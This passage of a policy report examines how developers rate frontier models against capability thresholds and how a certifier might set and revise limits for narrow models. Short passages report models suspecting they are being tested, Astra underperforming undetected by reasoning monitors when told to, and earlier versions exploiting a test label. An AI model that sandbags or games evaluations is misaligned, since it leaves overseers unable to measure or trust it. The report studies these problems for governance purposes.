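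Outsiders can't easily check how well these arrangements work. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI preparedness team* that the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but that OpenAI says the team still exists.

### The biology scores behind one "High" rating

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) sets out the steps from test scores to a rating in unusual detail. A model is "High" in biology if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known severe threats. OpenAI assumes that the main obstacle for novices is laboratory skill, especially the practical know-how that experienced scientists seldom write down. It therefore tests whether a model can work out why an experiment failed and how to fix it:

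| Test | Indicative threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting (322 questions) | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Published laboratory procedures (108 questions) | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Unwritten know-how (60 questions) | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Unpublished laboratory procedures (156 questions) | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

The know-how threshold comes from the experts' most common answers. The other three are set at the score of an expert who does better than about 80% of colleagues, but the groups of experts had only 36, 19 and 12 people. In a group of 12, only two or three people score above the 80th percentile, so choosing 12 different scientists could have changed the threshold by several points.

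Astra exceeded three of the four thresholds after the adjustment for refusals, and OpenAI treated it as "High" as a precaution. OpenAI added that laboratory studies might change this conclusion. It judged the four results together, without a formula for combining them.

The result of the know-how test depended on how OpenAI scored refusals and evasive answers. Astra answered 38 of the 60 questions correctly, and OpenAI counted another 16 as successes because the model had refused to answer or had avoided the dangerous part. OpenAI trains its models to decline some biology questions, so the raw score understates how many they could answer correctly.

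A certifier faces the same problem when an applicant trains its model to decline questions outside its field, but the certifier can't use the same solution. If refusals counted as correct, a model that declined every question would score 100%, and a truly narrow model would fail. The certifier should instead require a version of the model without the refusal training, like the one OpenAI used in its "Critical" biology tests.

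To reach that level, a model would have to help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat or complete the whole engineering process without human intervention. OpenAI used four tests of biological prediction, and Astra fell short on all of them. In one, it ranked altered virus shells by how well they would assemble and package DNA. Its ranking had a correlation of 0.528 with the laboratory results. The threshold was 0.600, and a simple baseline built on a freely available protein model scored 0.288. In another test, Astra predicted how well three bat coronaviruses would enter the cells of different mammals, and its best score was 0.45 against a threshold of 0.75.

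OpenAI concluded from these results that Astra was not "Critical" in biology. This is a rule-out argument. Predicting the outcome of a known experiment should be easier than designing a new pathogen, so failing at prediction is evidence that a model can't do the design. But OpenAI admits that the thresholds were difficult to set. It consulted 14 outside experts for three of the tests and calls the resulting numbers preliminary.

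One of the tests it retired shows how a low score can mislead. The model had to identify which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target, without being told that only one would. Some unfinished versions of the model inferred that there was only one from a label in the test software containing "single_true". The finished Astra scored 0.0%, although picking one candidate at random would be right one time in five. A certifier who sees a score that far below chance should find out how the model was answering before concluding that it lacks the knowledge.

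### Safeguards without proof of danger

The first major decision of this kind came in May 2025, with Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* at the time allowed the company to release a model whose abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the policy's thresholds, or one that had crossed a threshold if the company applied stricter safeguards called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3). Anthropic applied ASL-3 to Opus 4 without having established that the model had crossed the threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It explained that it had clearly ruled this out for every earlier model but could no longer do so for Opus 4.

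Anthropic's evidence included a test in which people drew up plans to acquire a biological weapon. Those with only ordinary internet resources averaged 25%, and those who also used Opus 4 averaged 63%, about 2.5 times as much. Anthropic considered a fivefold gain a significant extra risk and a gain of up to 2.8 times acceptable. The measured gain was within the acceptable limit, but each average had a margin of error of about 13 points, so the true gain could easily have been above it.

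OpenAI made a similar decision two months later, in July 2025, when it gave a "High" rating in biology to ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and use software on its own. It had warned in June that its models were approaching that rating. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, and described the rating as a precaution.

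OpenAI prepared for its "High" cybersecurity threshold before any model reached it. In August 2025, GPT-5 scored 27% on capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model breaks into practice systems to find hidden text. In November, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% (Axios, *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says*, 2025). OpenAI then began planning as though each new model could reach "High".

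GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, was the first model OpenAI treated that way. The company again lacked definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold, but could not rule it out. A month later, it extended the same kind of safeguards to a general-purpose model, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026).

### The evidence that GPT-6 Astra was "Critical"

Astra's cyber rating is different because OpenAI eventually had positive evidence. For the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI had ruled out "Critical" on the grounds that the model could not carry out complete attacks on hardened targets by itself. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, after a few days of testing Astra in August 2026, it could no longer rule out that level. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security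 controls and monitored other work more closely. On 1 September, twenty-five days after the first announcement, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model met the threshold.

The automated tests were not enough to settle whether Astra had crossed the threshold. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, in which a model uses publicly known flaws to attack the part of a web browser that runs programs. But OpenAI suspected that Astra had memorized some of these flaws from its training data. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it was given, recalled another known flaw, and used that to break in instead. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 flaws that became public after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, and also discovered and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

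OpenAI's security experts then gave Astra real targets. They supervised it for safety but were not allowed to suggest ideas or steer its research. Astra broke into a copy of a widely used browser in 29 hours, but the experts found that the copy lacked some of the usual protections. Astra took another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. It also found unknown flaws in an operating system and used one to gain higher privileges within 12 hours.

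An outside firm, Irregular, reached a less clear result. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges in real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it failed all seven of the hardest challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The two testers may have meant different things by "hardened", and OpenAI had to decide whether a browser and an operating system were enough to represent "many" systems. OpenAI chose the stricter reading, at some disadvantage to itself, but a company that wanted to avoid the rating could have applied the same wording to the same evidence and reached the opposite verdict.

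### Anthropic's decisions in late 2026

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers help with known weapons, and CB-2 covers help with novel ones. Since May 2026, a model has met CB-2 only if it could replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon, according to a summary in ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*. In September 2026 Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5.5 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2, and in November it concluded that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2 either.

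The evidence on Mythos 5.2 included exercises in which teams had 16 hours to work with the model. One scenario involved bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, and another involved rare-earth elements. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished in time without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without Mythos 5.2 would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 days for work done with Opus 5.5. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often overestimated how new its ideas were.

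These results come from Anthropic's system card, as quoted by thezvi in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. He agrees with the verdict but asks what higher number would have changed it. A saving of 15 working days sounds like a lot, and Anthropic seems to have relied on the poor feasibility scores to place the model below the threshold. Readers can't tell whether the next increase will matter unless they know in advance what score would be too high.

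The threshold for AI research has proved even harder to apply. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of this threshold. But it admitted that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than it would like. It published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway, so less depended on the decision.

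By November, METR had estimated that AI was speeding up research and development inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and perhaps as much as 3. Anthropic still judged that Mythos 5.2 had not reached its threshold, which is a doubling of the rate of progress. thezvi objected that nobody could be confident of that so soon after METR's estimate. The estimate concerned another internal model of roughly similar ability, and faster research does not necessarily accelerate capabilities by the same factor. But if the two factors are close, METR's estimate is too uncertain to show whether the threshold had been crossed.

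### Why ruling out fails before anyone shows danger

Most of these decisions arise because models pass the easy tests long before anyone can show that they are dangerous. Failing a rule-out test is strong evidence that a model is safe, but how strongly a pass indicates danger depends on how many harmless models also pass.

Suppose 10% of new models are dangerous, and a dangerous model passes an easy test 99% of the time. At first, only 20% of harmless models pass. A few years later, 95% of them do:

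| | 20% of harmless models pass | 95% of harmless models pass |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a model is dangerous if it fails | 0.14% | 2.2% |
| Chance that a model is dangerous if it passes | 35% | 10.4% |

In this invented example, a pass in the early period raises the chance of danger from 10% to 35%, which would justify an urgent investigation. In the later period, a pass barely changes the chance, and the tester can no longer rule danger out but has not found it either. Capture-the-flag exercises followed this course. They showed a large difference between models in 2025, but by September 2026 OpenAI had retired them as saturated. It is considering retiring two of its biology tests for the same reason.

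Developers can replace a saturated test with one closer to the real danger, but such tests take longer and cost more. A multiple-choice test takes hours, but experts had to supervise Astra for days for the browser attack, and laboratory trials can take months.

Models are also becoming better at recognising tests. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 expressed suspicion more often than other recent Claude models that they were being evaluated. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their behaviour in ordinary use harder to predict. OpenAI found that when it instructed Astra to underperform, the model could do so undetected by the monitors that read its reasoning. OpenAI has not shown that Astra does this unprompted, but the result makes a low score less reassuring.

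A certifier can still use the easy tests on weather or protein models, most of which would fail them. But a specialist built on a general model may pass the same tests as Astra, and the authority would then be just as uncertain.

### What happened when novices went into a laboratory

Passing a written test also doesn't mean that a model can help someone in a laboratory. In a randomized trial run in the summer of 2025 and reported by Hong and colleagues in February 2026, 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks that together resembled the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Some could use AI models and the internet, and the others could use only the internet. Of those with AI models, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without them.

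Models from the period of the 2025 "High" ratings did very well on written questions about laboratory problems, but they did not noticeably increase the number of novices who could finish the laboratory work. This is the best direct evidence against the fear behind those ratings.

But those percentages represent only four people in one group and five in the other. A standard calculation gives a 95% range for the effect of AI help from about 10 percentage points worse to 7 points better. The authority in the virus-design example would tolerate an increase of at most 5 points, so even this trial could not have ruled out a breach of its hazard ceiling. The AI group also did somewhat better on four of the five separate tasks. Hong and colleagues estimated that AI help multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

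The trial tested novices with models from mid-2025. It can't show what novices could do with the much stronger models of late 2026, or how much any model helps an expert develop something new, which is the concern behind CB-2. A certifier could still use the same method to test a single valuable model with a dangerous speciality, but a trial large enough to detect a 5-point increase would need several hundred people in each group.

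### An outside assessment of the frameworks

Developers have so much room for judgement partly because their frameworks promise little that outsiders can check. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The study was done for SaferAI, an organisation that rates how AI companies manage risk. The median score was 18%, with Anthropic highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%.

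They also calculated what a company would score if it adopted the best practice of any competitor on every criterion:

| Area | Median score | Score with every best practice |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Safeguards | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing risks and setting thresholds | 17% | 39% |

A company that adopted every best practice would score 54% overall, three times the median. The right-hand column is lowest for analysing risks and setting thresholds, so companies could learn less from one another about these than about governance.

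Under the standard that Stelling and colleagues apply, a company should first state how much risk it will accept, as a probability and a severity of harm. It should then pair each measurable sign of danger with a measurable standard that its safeguards must meet once the model reaches that sign. Every company scored below 25% on stating the risk it would accept. Their thresholds often use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without any condition that an outsider could measure. Most companies also use phrases like "may consider" for important actions, such as pausing development, and do not make clear who makes the final decision.

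The assessment covers companies' written commitments, which may be better or worse than their practices. The scoring is partly subjective, and the comparison with nuclear power and aviation is demanding for a much younger industry. Several companies have rewritten their frameworks since December 2025. But vague wording now has legal consequences, because California's frontier AI law allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework. Stelling and colleagues note that it remains unclear what would count as a violation.

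### When the applicant has to prove its case

A developer releasing a product under its own rules adds safeguards and carries on when it cannot rule out danger. An applicant for a narrow-model certificate is asking for an exemption from a law, so it should be refused if it cannot rule out generality, at least until it provides better evidence.

A developer also has much less to lose from caution than an applicant for certification does. Under the February 2026 policy, reaching Anthropic's weapons thresholds commits it to keep at least its ASL-3 protections, and reaching the automated-research threshold commits it to pursue goals in its own safety plan, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% in computation, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). These are real burdens, but the company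 keeps its product, whereas an applicant refused certification could lose the whole model. The applicant therefore has far more reason to dispute every test and every ambiguous word.

An authority therefore can't leave as much undecided as developers do. Before testing, it should settle how many tests a model must pass, how it will treat refusals and who makes the final decision. For a ceiling expressed in words, it should also publish examples of results that would pass and results that would fail. It could then answer thezvi's question about what number would have changed the verdict.

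Adding safeguards and carrying on is also riskier than it looks. Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that its filters for blocking help with biological weapons had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company also downgraded its earlier verdict. A certificate that depended on those filters would have been invalid for most of a year without the authority knowing, though the lapse does not show that anyone misused the model.

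OpenAI has since proposed moving some of the burden of proof onto developers. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that, under the December 2026 proposal, companies would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards each time a model was about to pass an agreed capability limit. OpenAI would base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity values are hard to compare between companies and do not capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. The proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits. Demonstrating adequate safeguards would allow a company to train a more general model, but no safeguard could make that model qualify as narrow.

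A certifier should also check what a developer's rating is based on before using it as evidence. OpenAI rated Astra "Critical" in cybersecurity because it saw the model break into real software, but "High" in biology because it could not rule out the danger. If a company builds a narrow tool on Astra, the certifier knows from the cyber rating to check whether the new model can also break into software. It also has reason to run its own biology tests, since the biology rating doesn't establish whether Astra has the dangerous ability.

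## Rules for keeping or changing a threshold

OpenAI has already retired some of the tests behind its ratings because too many models passed them. A certifying authority would have to replace tests too, and it might later change how much ability it considers acceptable. It needs to make these two decisions separately, because a new test can make a ceiling stricter or looser without anyone deciding to.

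### The level, the test and the score

A threshold has three parts: the level of ability that the authority will tolerate, the test that measures it, and the score that corresponds to that level on the test. Suppose the authority tolerates reasoning ability up to that of a preserved assistant from 2023, which scores 30% on a 400-question test, so the ceiling is 30%. If the questions leak, the authority needs a new test and a new score, but the level stays the same. If researchers find that models of that strength are more dangerous than previously thought, the authority should lower the level but can keep using the same test.

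Sometimes the measure becomes obsolete as well as the level. In the 1990s, American export controls defined a supercomputer by how many millions of theoretical operations it could perform per second. Ordinary computers soon reached that figure, and the Clinton administration revised it repeatedly to avoid harming the American computer industry. According to *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, the measure itself eventually became obsolete, and for several years the controls were ineffective at best. The article also warns that an American agency authorized only to update a FLOP figure might not be allowed to switch to another measure after a technical breakthrough. A law on narrow-model certificates should therefore state who may change the level, who may change the test and who may change the score.

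### Putting two tests on one scale

Exam boards have long had to make this year's pass mark mean the same as last year's, even though the questions differ. They link the two tests through something the tests have in common. Two tests for AI models can be linked by giving both to the same models or by using some of the same questions in both.

Linking through shared models is simpler. Suppose the authority has kept five models and runs all of them on both tests:

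| Preserved model | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 9% |
| B | 28% | 13% |
| C | 36% | 20% |
| D | 44% | 27% |
| E | 52% | 31% |
| Mean | 36% | 20% |
| Standard deviation | 11.3 points | 8.2 points |

The old ceiling of 30% is 6 points below the old mean. The authority converts that distance to the spread of the new test:

new ceiling = 20 + (8.2 / 11.3) × (30 − 36) ≈ 15.6%

If it had left the ceiling at 30%, model D would pass the new test, although it scored 44% on the old one.

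Linking through shared questions works even if no model has taken both tests. The authority includes some of the old questions in the new test and estimates the difficulty of every question from the results, using the S-shaped curve that relates ability to the chance of success. The zero point of such a scale is arbitrary, so the old ceiling must be converted to the new scale. If the shared questions have an average difficulty of 2.0 on the old scale and 1.4 on the new one, and the scales have the same spacing, every value is 0.6 lower on the new scale, and a ceiling at ability 2.5 becomes 1.9. If the new questions are split equally among difficulties 1, 3 and 4, a model with an ability of 1.9 should solve about 71%, 25% and 11% of them, respectively (with the steepness k set at 1). The ceiling on the new test is the average of these, about 36%.

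If the shared questions have leaked into the training data of newer models, they will look easier than they are, and this method will set the new ceiling too low. The authority would then refuse to certify some narrow models. Old preserved models cannot have been trained on questions written after them, which is one reason to prefer them as the link.

Neither method can link tests of different abilities. A quiz on legal facts and a week of unsupervised legal work may rank the same models differently, so no formula can convert a score on one into a score on the other. The models used to link two tests should also resemble the models being considered for certification. Scores from five general assistants may show a consistent relationship between two tests that does not hold for a model specialized in chemistry.

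Each link adds some error, and the errors build up if the authority always links a new test to the one before it. If each link has an independent error of 1 point, the typical total error after five replacements is about 2.2 points. Running the original preserved models on every new test avoids most of this buildup, and the guard band should cover the remaining error.

### Why a fixed FLOP line loosens by itself

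A cap on training computation needs revising because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. If the cap never changes, it allows more capable models each year.

Estimates of the speed differ enormously. The one that MIRI cites has the computation needed for a given ability falling about threefold a year. Epoch AI has put it at sixfold, with a range from no fall at all to fiftyfold, and a MIRI researcher has arrived at 16 to 60 times. The choice of estimate decides how long a cap of 10^24 FLOP would last:

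| Yearly fall in computation needed | What 10^24 FLOP achieves after two years, in today's FLOP | Time until it matches a 10^26 run of today |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 9 × 10^24 | 4.2 years |
| 6 times | 3.6 × 10^25 | 2.6 years |
| 16 times | 2.6 × 10^26 | 1.7 years |
| 60 times | 3.6 × 10^27 | 1.1 years |

The estimates probably disagree partly because they count different things. The cost of matching an ability can fall faster than the cost of reaching it first, because followers can copy methods and train on a stronger model's output. The evidence is also thin. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Joint Research Centre, points out that testing algorithmic efficiency at the scale of the largest models is prohibitively expensive, and that breakthroughs tend to come suddenly. A steady yearly rate may therefore be a poor guide to any particular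 year.

A halt should slow algorithmic progress, since MIRI's draft also restricts research on algorithms. Scher and colleagues still chose 10^24 FLOP partly as a buffer against improvements that happen anyway. They want the technical body to monitor runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP for such improvements and adjust the limits accordingly.

A ceiling on ability doesn't drift in this way. A model that scores 45% in coding fails a 30% ceiling whether its training took 10^24 FLOP or a hundredth of that. But the ceiling protects only against models that someone submits for testing. Under the MIRI draft, developers need no approval for training runs below 10^22 FLOP. If the compute needed to reach a given ability falls threefold each year, a run of that size would match today's 10^24 FLOP run after about four years. Unless the authority lowers the FLOP limits, increasingly capable models will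 go untested.

As algorithms improve, a FLOP threshold has to fall to hold ability constant. Erben and colleagues want the EU's threshold to rise because they think its best use is to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models. Frontier training runs have been growing four- to fivefold a year, so a threshold reviewed every six months would have to allow for a doubling between reviews. They would lower it only as a last resort, because a lower threshold catches many older models. Both positions are consistent with the same evidence on algorithms because the thresholds have different purposes. MIRI wants to keep new models below a dangerous ability, whereas a regulator uses the EU's threshold to decide which models to examine first. If a certifier copied the EU's upward revisions into a training cap, both the extra compute and the better algorithms would allow more capable models under the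 cap.

### Who may move a line, and how fast

MIRI's draft has the fastest procedure. If waiting would pose a security risk, the Director-General may change the FLOP limits immediately, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Executive Council approves it. Each council member has a veto, and the initial members are only the United States and China, so either country could end an emergency restriction after thirty days. The emergency power also covers the size of chip clusters and the boundaries of restricted research, but not the carve-outs for narrow systems. It would have to be extended to cover a ceiling for narrow-model certificates.

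The EU AI Act lets the Commission amend the 10^25 FLOP threshold by a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, when it judges an amendment necessary. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, then have three months to object, and either can extend this by another three. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that experts and EU governments had urged an update and that the Commission had not committed to one, although tens of models were expected to pass the threshold within months. The Act is also unclear about whether the threshold should go up or down. It lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons for an amendment. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold if the aim is to catch a fixed ability, but the complaint in 2026 was that it caught too many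 models.

The Commission moved much faster when it was only writing guidance, taking about three months to raise its working figure for a general-purpose model to 10^23 FLOP. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final guidance, shows that the figure also lost legal force: the draft presumed that a model above it was general-purpose unless the provider could rebut this, while the final version treats the figure only as an indication. Officials can quickly revise a number that binds nobody, but a certifier's ceiling has to bind applicants, so it may take longer to change.

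Under California's frontier AI law of 2025, known as SB 53, the state's Department of Technology must report to the legislature by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, on whether to update the law's definitions, including the threshold of 10^26 operations. According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, the department must consider whether developers can tell before training if the law will cover them, whether the check is simple, and whether outsiders can verify it. The department can only recommend changes, so the threshold stays the same until legislators pass a new law. An amended version of an earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required a new state division to issue binding regulations every year to update the definition, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1047*.

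Legislators can change a threshold quickly once they have a deal, as they did in New York. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the state's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers would amend it. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the amendment was introduced on 6 January 2026 and she signed it eighty days later, on 27 March. The original law covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million to train, as well as smaller models distilled from them. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the amendment kept the 10^26 line but removed the cost condition and the distilled models. Excluding distilled models narrows the law immediately, but without the cost condition it will widen as computation gets cheaper. Nobody had tested either version, because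 the law does not take effect until January 2027.

| Procedure | Trigger | Who decides | Direction | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft, emergency change | Security risk from waiting | Director-General, then Executive Council | Either, in practice stricter | Immediate, lapses after 30 days without approval |
| EU, 10^25 line | Need to reflect the state of the art | Commission, unless Parliament or Council objects | Either | At least several months, unused as of April 2026 |
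| EU, guidelines | Public consultation | Commission | Looser, 10^22 to 10^23 | About three months |
| California, SB 53 | Yearly review | Legislature, on a department's advice | Either | No deadline for acting on the advice |
| New York, RAISE Act | Agreement between governor and lawmakers | Legislature and governor | Both at once | Eighty days |

Giving the power to an American agency would not guarantee speed either. According to *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, an ordinary rule change with public comment takes from several months to several years, and White House review of important rules typically adds several more months. Agencies can skip steps for good cause. In October 2023, the Commerce Department's export bureau waived a thirty-day waiting period to restrict sales of AI chips to China.

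### Fixed lines against revised ones

Developers have good reason to want a stable threshold. Erben and colleagues estimate that a company plans its computing infrastructure 3 to 12 months before training starts, and that a large run then takes 2 to 6 months. If the authority changed the threshold every six months, it could change two or three times between a laboratory designing a model and submitting it. This would hurt university groups most, because they can't easily absorb a refusal.

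A fixed threshold also gives companies fewer chances to lobby. Each review lets companies argue for the number that suits them, and Erben and colleagues warn that companies might time their disclosures to influence the outcome. In a certification scheme, a company could publish weak results for its general models just before a review to make a lenient ceiling look safe. Even with a fixed threshold, applicants would still press for a favorable definition of their declared field or choice of test, where fewer outsiders are watching.

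Arnold and Bernardo (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, a set of comments from the Institute for Law & AI, take the opposite side and call updating "perhaps the most important element of an AI policy." They expect any threshold to become outdated by default, when it might cover models that have proved harmless, miss dangerous ones, or both. They acknowledge that companies fear surprises, that legislators fear agencies will stretch their powers, and that agencies may lack the expertise. They propose scheduled reviews, a named and properly funded body to conduct them, and a purpose clause that limits how far an update can go. For certificates, such a clause could allow the authority to revise a ceiling only to keep general or dangerous models from passing as narrow, not to protect an industry.

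Their case is convincing for FLOP lines, whose effect changes even if nobody revises them, but weaker for a ceiling on ability. Most problems with a ceiling, such as leaked questions, saturated tests or better elicitation methods, call for a new test or score for the same level of ability. The main reason to change the level itself is new evidence about harm, which arrives less often. The authority could therefore let technical staff replace tests under published linking rules and leave changes to the level to a slower, more political process.

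### Tightening quickly and loosening slowly

Delay in lowering a ceiling that is too high does more harm than delay in raising one that is too low. The earlier case had 1,000 applicants a year, five false certificates and a loss ratio of 99 to 1. If the ceiling is too high and the number of false certificates doubles, a six-month delay in lowering it lets through 2.5 extra general models on average, or about 250 units of loss. If the ceiling is too low and causes 20 extra wrongful refusals a year, a six-month delay in raising it adds 10 units of loss. An authority that accepts the 99 to 1 ratio should therefore require weaker evidence to lower the ceiling than to raise it.

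If an authority lowers the ceiling after every alarm without limit, the ceiling is pushed steadily down. Suppose it cuts the ceiling by 3 points each time, has two alarms a year, one of them false, and takes two years to reverse a mistaken cut. About two mistaken cuts are then in force at any time, so a ceiling that should be at 30% sits at 24%. If the authority could reverse a mistaken cut in three months, the average error would be less than 1 point.

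Emergency cuts to a threshold should expire unless someone confirms them within a set period, which is thirty days in MIRI's draft. That is long enough for some hazards. For example, OpenAI took twenty-five days to determine whether Astra had reached its "Critical" level in cybersecurity. But a laboratory trial with novices takes much longer, so a restriction on a biological model could expire before the results were available. A longer period for biology, perhaps six months, would suit these tests better.

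Under MIRI's rule, one country can use its veto to restore the looser limit. If the restriction instead stayed until both countries agreed to lift it, either could block the other's vaccine research indefinitely. A compromise would extend the restriction for a second period if independent testers reproduced the alarming result, regardless of the council members' views. The United States and China might not accept this limit on their vetoes, but it would base the extension on evidence.

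Scheduled reviews suit the slower decisions. A yearly review date lets developers plan, though some will rush to apply just before the threshold is tightened. Erben and colleagues suggest publishing the likely range of future thresholds in advance, and they mention that minimum intervals between changes would also add stability. They prefer continuous assessment by a permanent expert body, because a yearly committee can miss trends and loses its expertise between meetings. The two approaches can be combined if staff watch the evidence all year but change the threshold only at the review, except in an emergency.

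Expiry dates can also keep a threshold from staying in force through neglect, but their effect depends on which rule expires. If a training cap expires, a deadlock over renewal removes the protection. If the ceiling for certificates expires while the cap stays, the authority can't issue new exemptions, so applicants have a strong reason to press for a decision. A FLOP threshold could also fall by a third, or to a third of its value, each year unless officials vote to keep it. If the compute needed for a given level of ability falls to a third each year, a threshold of 10^24 FLOP would have to fall to 3.3 × 10^23 after one year and 1.1 × 10^23 after two to keep matching that level.

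### Certificates already issued

When a ceiling changes, the authority has to decide what happens to models that passed under the old one. If it adopts a new test but keeps the ceiling at the same level, it has no reason to cancel certificates, since the holders met the same standard. If a certified model later does much better on the new test than the link predicts, the authority should review that model, because the old test probably missed something. If the level rises, models that failed can apply again, and the authority can use the results it already holds for unchanged models.

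Lowering the threshold is the difficult case. Existing rules mostly exempt older models or give them time to comply. According to Orrick, providers of general-purpose models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply with the AI Act, and they need not retrain a model where that isn't feasible, as long as they disclose and justify what is missing. Scher and colleagues let models that predate the agreement stay in use, partly because many have published weights.

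A certifier that lowers a generality ceiling as a precaution could follow these examples and allow a transition of a year or two, so that a hospital or laboratory has time to replace a tool it relies on. But if tests reveal a new hazard, such as a certified protein model's ability to help someone make a virus more dangerous, the authority should suspend the certificate at once and hear the developer's objections afterwards, because two more years of use would defeat the purpose of the hazard ceiling. If the model's weights have been published, suspension can stop only lawful hosting, sale and further training.

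Fixed-term certificates make withdrawal less of a shock, because the holder knows from the start that the certificate will expire. The term should depend on how fast the model's measured ability could change. A weather model with no text in its training data might need a check every ten years, while a specialist model built on a language model might need one every year.

Frequent renewal also makes it more likely that a narrow model will lose its certificate by mistake. If models are tested every year, each test wrongly fails a narrow model 5% of the time, and the results are independent, 23% of narrow models would lose their certificates within five years. The authority can avoid most of these losses by pooling new results with old ones when the model has not changed. Repeating the same test is unlikely to expose a general model that wrongly passed the first time, so a renewal should use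 new questions and the latest elicitation methods.

### Certified models that someone modifies

A certificate covers only the version that the authority tested, so the rules must define when a modified model counts as a new one. Existing laws define this for other purposes, but too loosely for a certifier. The European Commission's rule depends on whether a modification uses more than a third of the original training computation, but Orrick notes that the rule applies only to modifications by outsiders. If the original provider develops the model further, it still counts as the same model, however much it changes.

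If a certified model was trained with 10^24 FLOP, the rule would let an outsider add 3.3 × 10^23 FLOP without a new test. That is more than thirty times the computation typically used in the fine-tuning that Davidson and colleagues reviewed. The original developer, who is best placed to add general abilities, would never need a new test.

California and New York count fine-tuning and later reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, toward their limit of 10^26 operations. This stops a developer from staying under the limit by splitting one large run into several small ones. But the total still measures only computation, and brief training in programming could turn a certified chemistry assistant into a capable coder while barely changing it.

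The certificate could instead identify the model by a digital fingerprint of its weights, which changes if anyone alters them. The holder would report every alteration, and the authority would decide how much to retest. For routine changes, the authority could borrow from MIRI's draft, in which the technical body approves a list of small modifications before a training run and the developer reports each one it makes. The list could include updating a weather model with last month's readings. Adding new text or code to the training data should require a full test.

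A system that combines models certified as narrow should need its own certificate. A chemistry assistant, a programming tool with a special coding ceiling and a planning program might each qualify as narrow, but together they could do research that none could do alone. Compute thresholds have a similar gap. Erben and colleagues consider a developer who joins ten models, each trained with 10^25 FLOP, into one. They recommend counting only the largest model's training compute, for practicality, but admit that developers could use this to hide computation.

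## How developers have rewritten their thresholds

No public authority has yet had to revise a ceiling for narrow models, but AI companies have been revising their own capability thresholds since 2023. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated a safety framework in 2025. Unlike a certifier's ceiling, these frameworks include a promise about what the company will do once a model crosses the threshold. A company can therefore loosen its framework without changing the threshold, by testing less often or promising less.

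Stelling and colleagues found that some companies appeared to have weakened their commitments without clear justification. They add that outsiders can't easily tell legitimate adaptation from weakening unless a company publishes a log of its changes and the reasons for them. Anthropic publishes such a log, so its history is the easiest to follow.

### Anthropic's testing rules, 2023 to 2025

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, set exact testing rules. The company would retest whenever effective compute, which combines the amount of computation with the efficiency of the algorithms, had grown fourfold. It would also retest every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and other later improvements. The tests needed a sixfold buffer, so a model that passed could grow sixfold in effective compute before reaching the threshold. After fourfold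 growth, it would still have to grow by another factor of 1.5 to reach it.

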